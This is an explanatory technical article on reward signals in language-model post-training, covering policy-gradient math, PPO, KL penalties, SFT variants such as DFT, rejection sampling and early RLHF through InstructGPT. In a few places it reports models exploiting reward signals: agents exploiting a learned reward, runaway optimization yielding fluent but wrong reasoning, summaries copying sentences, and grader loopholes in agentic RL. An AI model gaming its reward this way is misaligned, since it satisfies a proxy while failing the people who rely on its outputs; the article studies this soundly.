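# Reward signals in language model training, from supervised fine-tuning to single-turn and agentic reinforcement learning

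## The policy-gradient update that every stage shares

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after any stretch of text. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which they call pretraining. The pretrained model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of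 his two terms and stops.

That further training is called post-training. It runs in stages that differ mainly in the source of their reward signal, which is whatever determines which outputs the training makes more or less likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the signal comes from demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. In preference-based reinforcement learning (RL), it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on comparisons between answers until it can score a new one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, which is a program that might check the answer against a known solution or run tests on it. Agentic RL scores a long series of actions in which the model calls tools and receives their results.

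All four stages use nearly the same calculation to turn a signal into a change in the network's weights. This calculation is a policy-gradient update, which raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its score.

### The model as a policy

At each position in an answer the network computes one number per token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities, $\pi(i)=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Software then draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

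$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

These products get very small. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so implementations work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last output. A trajectory is the record of that attempt, and producing one is called a rollout. Lambert points out that one can also treat the entire answer as a single action with a single reward, and much of the software does. The choice matters when different tokens should get different shares of the credit.

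Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is right. A grader (any process that assigns reward, whether a program, a model or a person) gives 1 for C and 0 for the others, so the model's expected reward is 0.1.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. The grader may be a person or a test suite, and nobody can differentiate either one. Fortunately nobody has to, because only the probabilities depend on $\theta$:

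$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, which leaves an average over the model's own outputs that we can estimate by sampling. We draw some answers, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction of increasing expected reward.

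The same derivation covers long episodes. The probability of a trajectory also includes the probabilities of the environment's responses, but after taking logarithms these are separate terms that don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Developers can therefore train a model on a web browser session without knowing how the browser works internally. Williams already treated episodes of $k$ steps with one reward at the end. In that version, every step's term gets the same multiplier, regardless of how much the step contributed.

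In the three-answer example, the gradient of $\log\pi(\mathrm{C})$ with respect to the logits is $1-\pi$ for C and $-\pi$ for the others, which gives (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) for A, B and C. Imitating a demonstration of C always moves the logits in this direction. REINFORCE gives the same update only when the model samples C, which happens one time in ten. Samples of A and B receive zero reward and change nothing, so the expected RL gradient is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), one tenth of the imitation gradient.

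*RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on each prompt. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, ordinary RL follows $\nabla p$ with weight 1, while maximum likelihood, the objective behind imitation, follows it with weight $1/p$. As $p$ approaches zero, the RL gradient vanishes but the imitation gradient does not. If C had probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the expected push on its logit would be about 0.001 under RL and 0.999 under imitation. About 98 percent of 16-sample batches would contain no C, and the RL update from those batches would be exactly zero.

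How much this slows learning depends on the setting. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, for a simple softmax policy trained with exact gradients, the expected reward after $t$ steps falls short of the best possible by at most $5/(tc^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had during training. This bound is $500/t$ if $c$ is 0.1 and $5{,}000{,}000/t$ if $c$ is 0.001. The actual shortfall may be smaller, since this is an upper bound. A language model also shares its weights across prompts, so training on easier questions can raise the probability of C on a hard one before the model has ever sampled it there.

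*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closes part of the gap by dividing the summed update by the number of correct samples, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. In the three-answer case with ten samples, this raises the expected update from 10 percent of the imitation gradient to 65 percent, because the chance of at least one C among ten draws is 0.65. If C had probability 0.001, the figure would be 1 percent. No reweighting helps on a prompt where every sample failed. Another drawback is that a lone sample marked correct gets full weight even if the grader scored it wrongly.

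### Baselines and advantages

Rewards of 0 and 1 give a noisy gradient estimate. If one sample in ten earns a reward, the other nine contribute nothing and that one produces a large update. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces the noise. It leaves the average update unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]=0$, and multiplying by a constant $b$ still gives zero. Williams required only that $b$ not depend on the output it is applied to. The difference $R-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than the policy does on average.

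For a softmax policy, *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the update from one sample as $(R-b)$ times 1 minus the probability for the sampled answer, and $(R-b)$ times minus the probability for each of the others. With the average reward of 0.1 as the baseline, the three possible samples have these effects:

| Sampled answer | How often | Advantage | Push on the logits of A, B, C |
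|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.04, +0.03, +0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.06, −0.07, +0.01 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.54, −0.27, +0.81 |

The rows, weighted by how often each occurs, still average to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), and the variance is about a sixth lower than without the baseline. Wrong answers now provide a little information. When the model samples A and fails, the logit of B rises three times as much as that of C, because a penalty on A does not indicate which of the alternatives is right.

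Williams remarked that the theory gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and researchers have tried several. One method samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each, which Lambert notes keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO, the algorithm most associated with RLVR, also compares answers within such a group. These group methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. A value function takes more compute. It is a separate network, usually as large as the policy, that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, so each token can have its own advantage. In Lambert's example, an answer earns a reward of 0.73 and the predictions rise from 0.45 to 0.73 over its length, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to zero.

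### Reusing samples: importance weights and PPO

REINFORCE is on-policy because its derivation assumes that the outputs come from the current model. Training on outputs from any other source, such as an older copy of the model, a different model or a person, is off-policy. After a single update, the existing samples are therefore slightly off-policy. However, generating text is slow, and Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch.

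An importance weight corrects for staleness. It is the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)$ of the output's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. If the probability of output C has risen from 0.1 to 0.15, each C in the old batch should count 1.5 times, because the current policy would draw it 1.5 times as often. The old probability is unknown for a human demonstration. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that most methods for learning from such data set the denominator to 1, and they concede that the theory does not fully justify this choice.

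Large ratios also make for large and erratic updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. Their method, PPO, maximizes the average over samples of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a sampled C with a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once $\rho$ passes 1.2, that is, once C's probability passes 0.12, and from there this sample contributes no gradient. For a sampled A with a negative advantage the push stops below 0.48. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If C has slipped to 0.07 the gradient stays on and pulls it back up.

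Clipping removes C's gradient once its probability passes 0.12, but one oversized step or updates from other samples can still carry it further. If each batch raised C's probability by exactly a fifth, it would take twelve batches to get from 0.1 to 0.89. Because the limit is relative, it gives rare outputs little absolute room to grow, so an answer at 0.001 loses its gradient at 0.0012. Lambert describes the same problem for rare but important tokens in long answers. A later variant, CISPO, clips only the weight so that every token keeps some gradient.

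The original paper's evidence for clipping comes from simulated robot control. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on seven tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best of several penalties on the size of the update averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, below the random policy, because training went badly wrong on one task. A pretrained language model is a very different starting point, so these results provide little evidence of how much clipping matters there.

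Large training runs are now only approximately on-policy because they generate text on one set of machines and update weights on another, so the copy of the model that writes the answers lags behind the one being trained. Lambert adds that even with identical weights, generation software and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Open-source frameworks correct for this with a further importance weight, which they cap (one of them at 2) to keep a single token from dominating the update.

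### The KL penalty

PPO's ratio limits how far the model moves from one batch to the next. Nothing in it limits the total distance over thousands of batches. For that, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the current model's outputs of the difference in log-probability between the two models:

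$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The penalty is needed because most rewards are proxies for what developers want, and a reward model in particular becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Lambert lists signs of runaway optimization: repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches very wrong answers.

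Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the reference and $\beta=1$, the optimum gives C only 0.23, and A remains the most likely answer at 0.51. A model that always answered C would have a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ and a net score of −1.3, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged reference. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum puts C above 0.999. In both optima, A stays exactly twice as likely as B because they have the same reward. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero regardless of its reward.

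Some systems include the penalty in the reward, while others add it to the loss as a separate term. According to Lambert, many RLVR systems have dropped the penalty.

### Five questions about a reward signal

Several groups have written the whole family as one formula. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) restates a version from the makers of GRPO, in which a method consists of a source of outputs, a rule that evaluates them and a resulting weight on each token's log-probability gradient. Lv and colleagues split the update into four factors: the gradient of the output's probability, an advantage, a probability in the denominator, and a mask such as PPO's clip. SFT fits in as the case where every demonstration has an advantage of 1. They conclude that SFT and RL do not conflict and can share a single loss. That is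 right about the algebra. It settles much less about what a model learns, because a formula this general leaves the data and the advantage open, and in the three-answer case those alone made a tenfold difference to the gradient. The useful comparisons are between the signals themselves:

1. Who supplies the signal? It may be the writer of a demonstration, a reward model, a verifier or some other grader.
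2. On whose outputs? An on-policy signal corrects what the model actually does, but it can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes.
3. How often within an episode? A demonstration supplies a target for every token. A verifier may return one number after thousands of them.
4. How can it be wrong? The update has no access to the intended task, and it reinforces a mistaken score just as strongly as a correct one.
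5. How do developers test for that? Each kind of error needs its own check, ideally one that does not rely on the same grader.

Agentic RL differs from single-turn RL mostly in the structure of the episode. A single-turn episode ends after one model answer, while an agentic episode has many turns, each consisting of a model output followed by a reply from a user, tool or environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes single-turn RL as a one-step decision problem and agentic RL as a many-step one. In the agentic case, the model observes only part of the environment's state, its actions include tool calls as well as text, and it can receive rewards before the episode ends.

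| Stage | Who supplies the signal | On whose outputs | How often | How it can be wrong | How developers test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The writer of the demonstrations, a person or another model | The writer's (off-policy) | Every token | Errors or bad habits in the examples | Review and filtering of examples; trials on new tasks |
| Preference-based RL | A reward model fitted to comparisons | The model's own | Usually once, after the answer | High scores for traits people do not value, such as length | Comparisons held out from the reward model's training |
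| RLVR | A verifier | The model's own | Usually once, after the answer | Wrong answers accepted, right ones rejected | Answers of known correctness run through the verifier |
| Agentic RL | A verifier or other grader that inspects the outcome | The model's own actions, with the environment's replies in between | Often once after many turns, sometimes at steps | Faulty tasks; loopholes in the environment or grader | Reference solutions; reading of trajectories |

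## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage after pretraining, as it was for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. The demonstrations come from human writers or from a stronger model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a robot or program learns from recorded expert actions without any reward.

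### A target for every token

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y^*$, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative log probabilities the model assigns to the demonstrated tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens rather than its own, so the loss on all 500 tokens of a 500-token answer can be computed in one pass, without generating any text.

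The loss raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration begins "Canberra". The model gives 0.4 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "The", which could begin the sentence "The capital is Canberra". The negative gradient on the three logits is +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The loss pushes down the wrong answer and the start of a right one equally, because they have the same probability and the loss has no term for whether an alternative is bad.

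Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a case in which minimizing cross-entropy selects a policy that is wrong a quarter of the time over one that is never wrong. Each question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the demonstrator picks between the correct ones with equal probability. One candidate policy does the same. Each of the others puts probability 5/8 on one correct answer, 1/8 on the other and 1/4 on the wrong one. If no question repeats in the training set, at least one of these other policies puts 5/8 on every demonstrated answer. Its training loss is 0.47 per question, against 0.69 for the perfect policy, so it is selected. Testing on new questions would reveal this particular failure, since the selected policy's loss on them averages about 1.27. Dhanakshirur and colleagues add a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely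 the model spreads its probability, and report higher accuracy in mathematics and coding.

### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, offered a different diagnosis. They write the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible answers, of which only the demonstration counts, and then multiply and divide by the model's own probability:

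$$-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an on-policy policy gradient. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and each match is weighted by $1/\pi$. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight becomes too large when the demonstration is unlikely, which makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the result "gradient explosion" in *GFT*.

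The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the three-answer example, where the right answer C has probability 0.1, the weight on C is 10, but the model samples C only one time in ten. The average push on C's logit is therefore 0.9, the same as in ordinary SFT. At a probability of 0.001, the weight is 1,000, but a match occurs only one time in a thousand. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the sampling probability cancels the weight, so the gradient on the logits stays bounded. The estimate would be extremely noisy if software sampled answers from the model and waited for a match, but SFT avoids that noise by reading the answer from a file.

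The identity also holds for every SFT run, including those that generalise well, so it can't by itself explain why some generalise badly. (Whether SFT generalises worse than RL at all has also been disputed.) Imitation does give extra weight to unlikely outputs, but whether that is a mistake is an empirical question.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. This gives the gradient of $-p$ instead of $-\log p$. In the three-answer example, C gets a push of 0.09, equal to the expected RL push.

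| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT push on its logit | DFT push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

DFT therefore learns most from tokens about which the model is undecided and almost nothing from tokens that it considers very unlikely.

The reported gains from DFT are large. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems, and measured their average accuracy on five benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, scored 15.92% before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered its score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%.

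Wu and colleagues' own ablation is evidence against the theory behind DFT. The derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, but weighting by that probability scored 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. This is to be expected, because the probability of a long answer is close to zero, which makes the update close to zero too. DFT works only when each token has its own weight, a change that Wu and colleagues made for numerical stability.

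A better explanation is that DFT makes the model more certain. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that if every DFT step reached its optimum, the new distribution over next tokens would be proportional to the old one times the distribution in the data. After $k$ steps, it would be proportional to the starting distribution times the data's distribution raised to the power $k$. Suppose 60 percent of demonstrations continue with one token and 40 percent with another that is just as good, and the model initially gives them equal probability. SFT settles at 60 to 40. DFT would give the more common token 88 percent after five optimal steps and 98 percent after ten. Real steps are much smaller, so the probabilities would move in the same direction but more slowly.

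Being more certain helps a model when the test samples from its full distribution, as Wu and colleagues' test did at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so lower values favour likely tokens. If each token had a 1 percent chance of ruining a solution, fewer than 1 in 100 solutions of 500 tokens would succeed. At 0.1 percent, about 61 in 100 would.

Wu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.15 with DFT and 23.62 with SFT. Hu and colleagues tested the same model at a temperature of 0.7 and found a much smaller advantage for DFT, 35.93 against 33.86. They also trained on 10,000 examples instead of 100,000 and used a lower learning rate. But the untrained model scored 33.72 in their evaluation and 21.25 in Wu and colleagues', so the change in testing alone made nearly as large a difference as Wu and colleagues had found between DFT and SFT. Hu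 and colleagues also measured how often at least one of eight samples was correct, which fell from 61.08 for the untrained model to 57.54 with SFT and 49.81 with DFT. This suggests that DFT had narrowed the range of solutions the model tries.

Li, He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with ordinary SFT, training only a small set of added weights, and froze the resulting model. They then trained gates that control how strongly the added weights act at each token. Training the gates to reduce entropy, with no information about which answers were right, raised the average from 15.47 to 37.84, about five points above DFT. When they instead trained the same gates on the demonstrations with cross-entropy, the model reached only 16.17.

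### Where DFT fails, and what its successors changed

Giving unlikely tokens less weight in training makes it hard for a model to learn anything to which it assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Objectives that give unlikely tokens less weight worked better where the model was already strong, log loss worked better where it was weak, and neither was consistently better in between.

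Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, traced DFT's instability to drift. DFT gives tokens more weight as they become more likely, which makes them more likely still, and nothing keeps the model near its starting point. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained model. When they trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions, its average score went from 31.38 before training to 33.37 with SFT, 29.19 with DFT and 42.03 with ASFT. The penalty helped here only when combined with DFT's weights, as SFT with the penalty scored 30.95. In mathematics the penalty made less difference, and with 30,000 examples DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT, at 27.66 to 27.18.

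In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) identified a similar problem in ordinary SFT. When they derived its loss from a more general imitation objective, the KL term became a constant and dropped out of the gradient. They compensated with a smaller learning rate, which raised one model's win rate after subsequent preference training from 15.6 to 21.5 percent.

Several methods from 2026 take the weights from a source other than the model being trained. *PriFT* (2026) uses the probabilities of a frozen copy of the starting model, so the training target no longer moves. Hu and colleagues also give the frozen copy the correct final answer and put more weight on tokens that make that answer more likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version scored 42.73, and 64.69 when one success in eight attempts was enough, so it avoided the loss of variety seen with DFT. *Online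 Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights whole demonstrations instead of individual tokens. It has the model attempt each problem twice and multiplies the loss by the model's failure rate, so a problem the model solves both times contributes nothing.

All these weights are zero or positive, so they can shrink the push towards a demonstrated token but never reverse it. They also don't evaluate the model's own answers, which GFT does. For each problem, GFT compares one demonstration, three answers from a larger model and four of the model's own, and gives below-average answers a negative advantage. It applies DFT's weight only to tokens below a probability threshold. On the MATH benchmark, Gan and colleagues report scores of 60.66 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT, 64.35 with DFT and 70.50 with GFT. GFT is RL in most respects, since it uses a grader and samples from the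 policy.

### Errors that compound

During training the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. After one mistake it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where more mistakes are likely. Rewriting the gradient as an expectation over the model's next tokens doesn't fix this, because the text before each token still comes from the demonstrator.

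In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert visits, and each bad step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ counts the steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can affect. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the learner could lose up to 10 steps of a 100-step episode, but all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If it could always recover at the next step, the losses would be about 0.1 and 1.

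The quadratic growth depends on how one measures the errors. Dylan Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), analysed learners that minimise the log loss summed over whole trajectories, which is what SFT does. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

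The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the learner's distribution over complete trajectories is from the expert's. On the right, $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Episode length doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the right side is about 0.004. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the episode is at most a small constant times this value. If each episode earns a single reward between 0 and 1, the expected loss in reward is no larger than that chance.

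Compounding errors are thus avoidable when there are enough complete demonstrations, the total reward stays bounded as episodes grow, and some candidate policy can reproduce the expert. The last condition may not hold for language models, because a demonstrator may have looked something up or know more than the model does, and no amount of imitation makes up for that. Long tasks are also expensive to demonstrate, which keeps the number of demonstrations $n$ small. One response is to have a teacher model score the learner's own text, as in on-policy distillation. An older and simpler response is to have the model produce its own demonstrations.

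### Imitating the model's own successes

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, and the developers fine-tune it on the attempts that reach the right answer, then repeat the process. The general practice is called rejection sampling, and *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, calls it reinforced fine-tuning.

The result is a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. The SFT gradient on the kept answers is the sum of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over successes, which equals the sum of $R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over all attempts, because failures have $R=0$. Dividing this sum by the number of attempts gives the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline. Wen and colleagues separate the version with a baseline into a part from successes and a part from failures. In the three-answer example, successes contribute 0.081 of the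 average push on C and failures contribute 0.009, while filtered imitation gets the whole 0.09 from successes. Discarding the failures therefore doesn't change the average gradient, as long as the samples are fresh, but it makes the estimate noisier than the version with a baseline.

In practice, developers train on each batch for many steps, and the equivalence weakens as the model moves away from the one that wrote the answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a trade-off in training without negative examples. The objective has an upper limit and training stays stable, but the model stays close to the policy that produced the data, so it makes limited progress before it needs new samples. STaR also departs from the equivalence because it gives the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it failed, so the model writes those explanations from a different prompt than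 the one used in training.

The filter also affects what the model learns. A problem that the model solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves once in ten, unless developers cap the number per problem. If the filter checks only final answers, the model also learns to imitate the bad reasoning in solutions that happened to reach the right answer.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Imitating these gave an average score of 23.97, compared with 18.01 for SFT on the NuminaMath solutions. GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training and also uses the incorrect ones, reached 32.00. DFT on the same filtered answers reached 35.43, although testing at temperature 1.0 again favours DFT. *Agent Q* also reports that filtered imitation tends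 to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning.

### What SFT demands

SFT needs demonstrators who can do the task, and their quality can matter as much as the choice of loss. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 45,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, after removing solutions that failed an automatic check. Plain SFT then scored 29.16, close to DFT's score on the original data, although this run made three passes over the examples. Demonstrations from a stronger model don't always help, however. When Gan and colleagues mixed answers from a 72-billion-parameter model into the SFT data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's MATH score barely changed, from 60.66 to 60.41.

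The targets should also fit what the model has already learned. SFT can add facts, as the Natural Questions result shows, but a demonstration also teaches a manner of answering. A model that has learned nothing about a person can still reduce its loss on a biography by learning that such questions get a precise date. It may then give an equally precise date for someone else it has learned nothing about. Developers can lower this risk by sampling the model's answers before training and writing "I don't know" as the target where it lacks the fact. Filtered imitation has less of this problem because the model itself produced every target, though a lucky guess can still pass the filter.

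Held-out loss, the cross-entropy on demonstrations kept out of training, is a weak test of all this because it doesn't measure whether the probability not given to the demonstrated text goes to right answers or wrong ones. It is also computed with the demonstrator's text as context at every step, so it misses errors that compound when the model generates its own text. It can even rank a worse method above a better one. Wu and colleagues found that DFT lowers the probability of many demonstrated tokens, mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which raises the loss but has little to do with whether the solution is right.

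Developers therefore have to sample complete answers and grade them, preferably at more than one temperature and with several attempts per problem. They should also grade the model from before fine-tuning, because SFT can lower performance. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 NuminaMath solutions with ordinary SFT, its average score in mathematics fell from 42.69 to 36.41.

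## Human preferences as a learned reward, from 2017

A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task, but judging an answer often takes less skill than writing one. Many people can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write either. A comparison also contains information that a demonstration lacks, because it identifies a worse answer as well as a better one. When the demonstrated answer was "Canberra", imitation pushed down "Sydney" and "The" by the same amount, even though "The" could begin a correct answer. A rater who compares "Sydney" with "The capital is Canberra" will prefer the second.

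In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned human judgments into a reward for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and an RL algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task giving feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward formula by hand. Raters had to keep comparing clips during training, because otherwise the agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

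Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Using 5,000 human choices, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred the results to the original model's in 88 and 86 percent of cases respectively. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some raters seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. On one summary task, the researchers agreed with the hired raters on only 46 percent of four-way choices, compared with the 25 percent expected from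 guessing.

In OpenAI's next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put more work into training the raters. They gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback, and raters agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way choices. Raters preferred the Reddit summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the original posters' own in 61 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

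### InstructGPT's three steps

The method now had a name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for SFT, using about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the SFT model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

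Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. But these pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled pairs from different prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they instead processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. These comparisons combine the effects of demonstrations and RL. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better measures what the preference stages added, and there raters preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time.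 RL also lowered performance on several public language benchmarks, but mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL updates recovered most of the loss.

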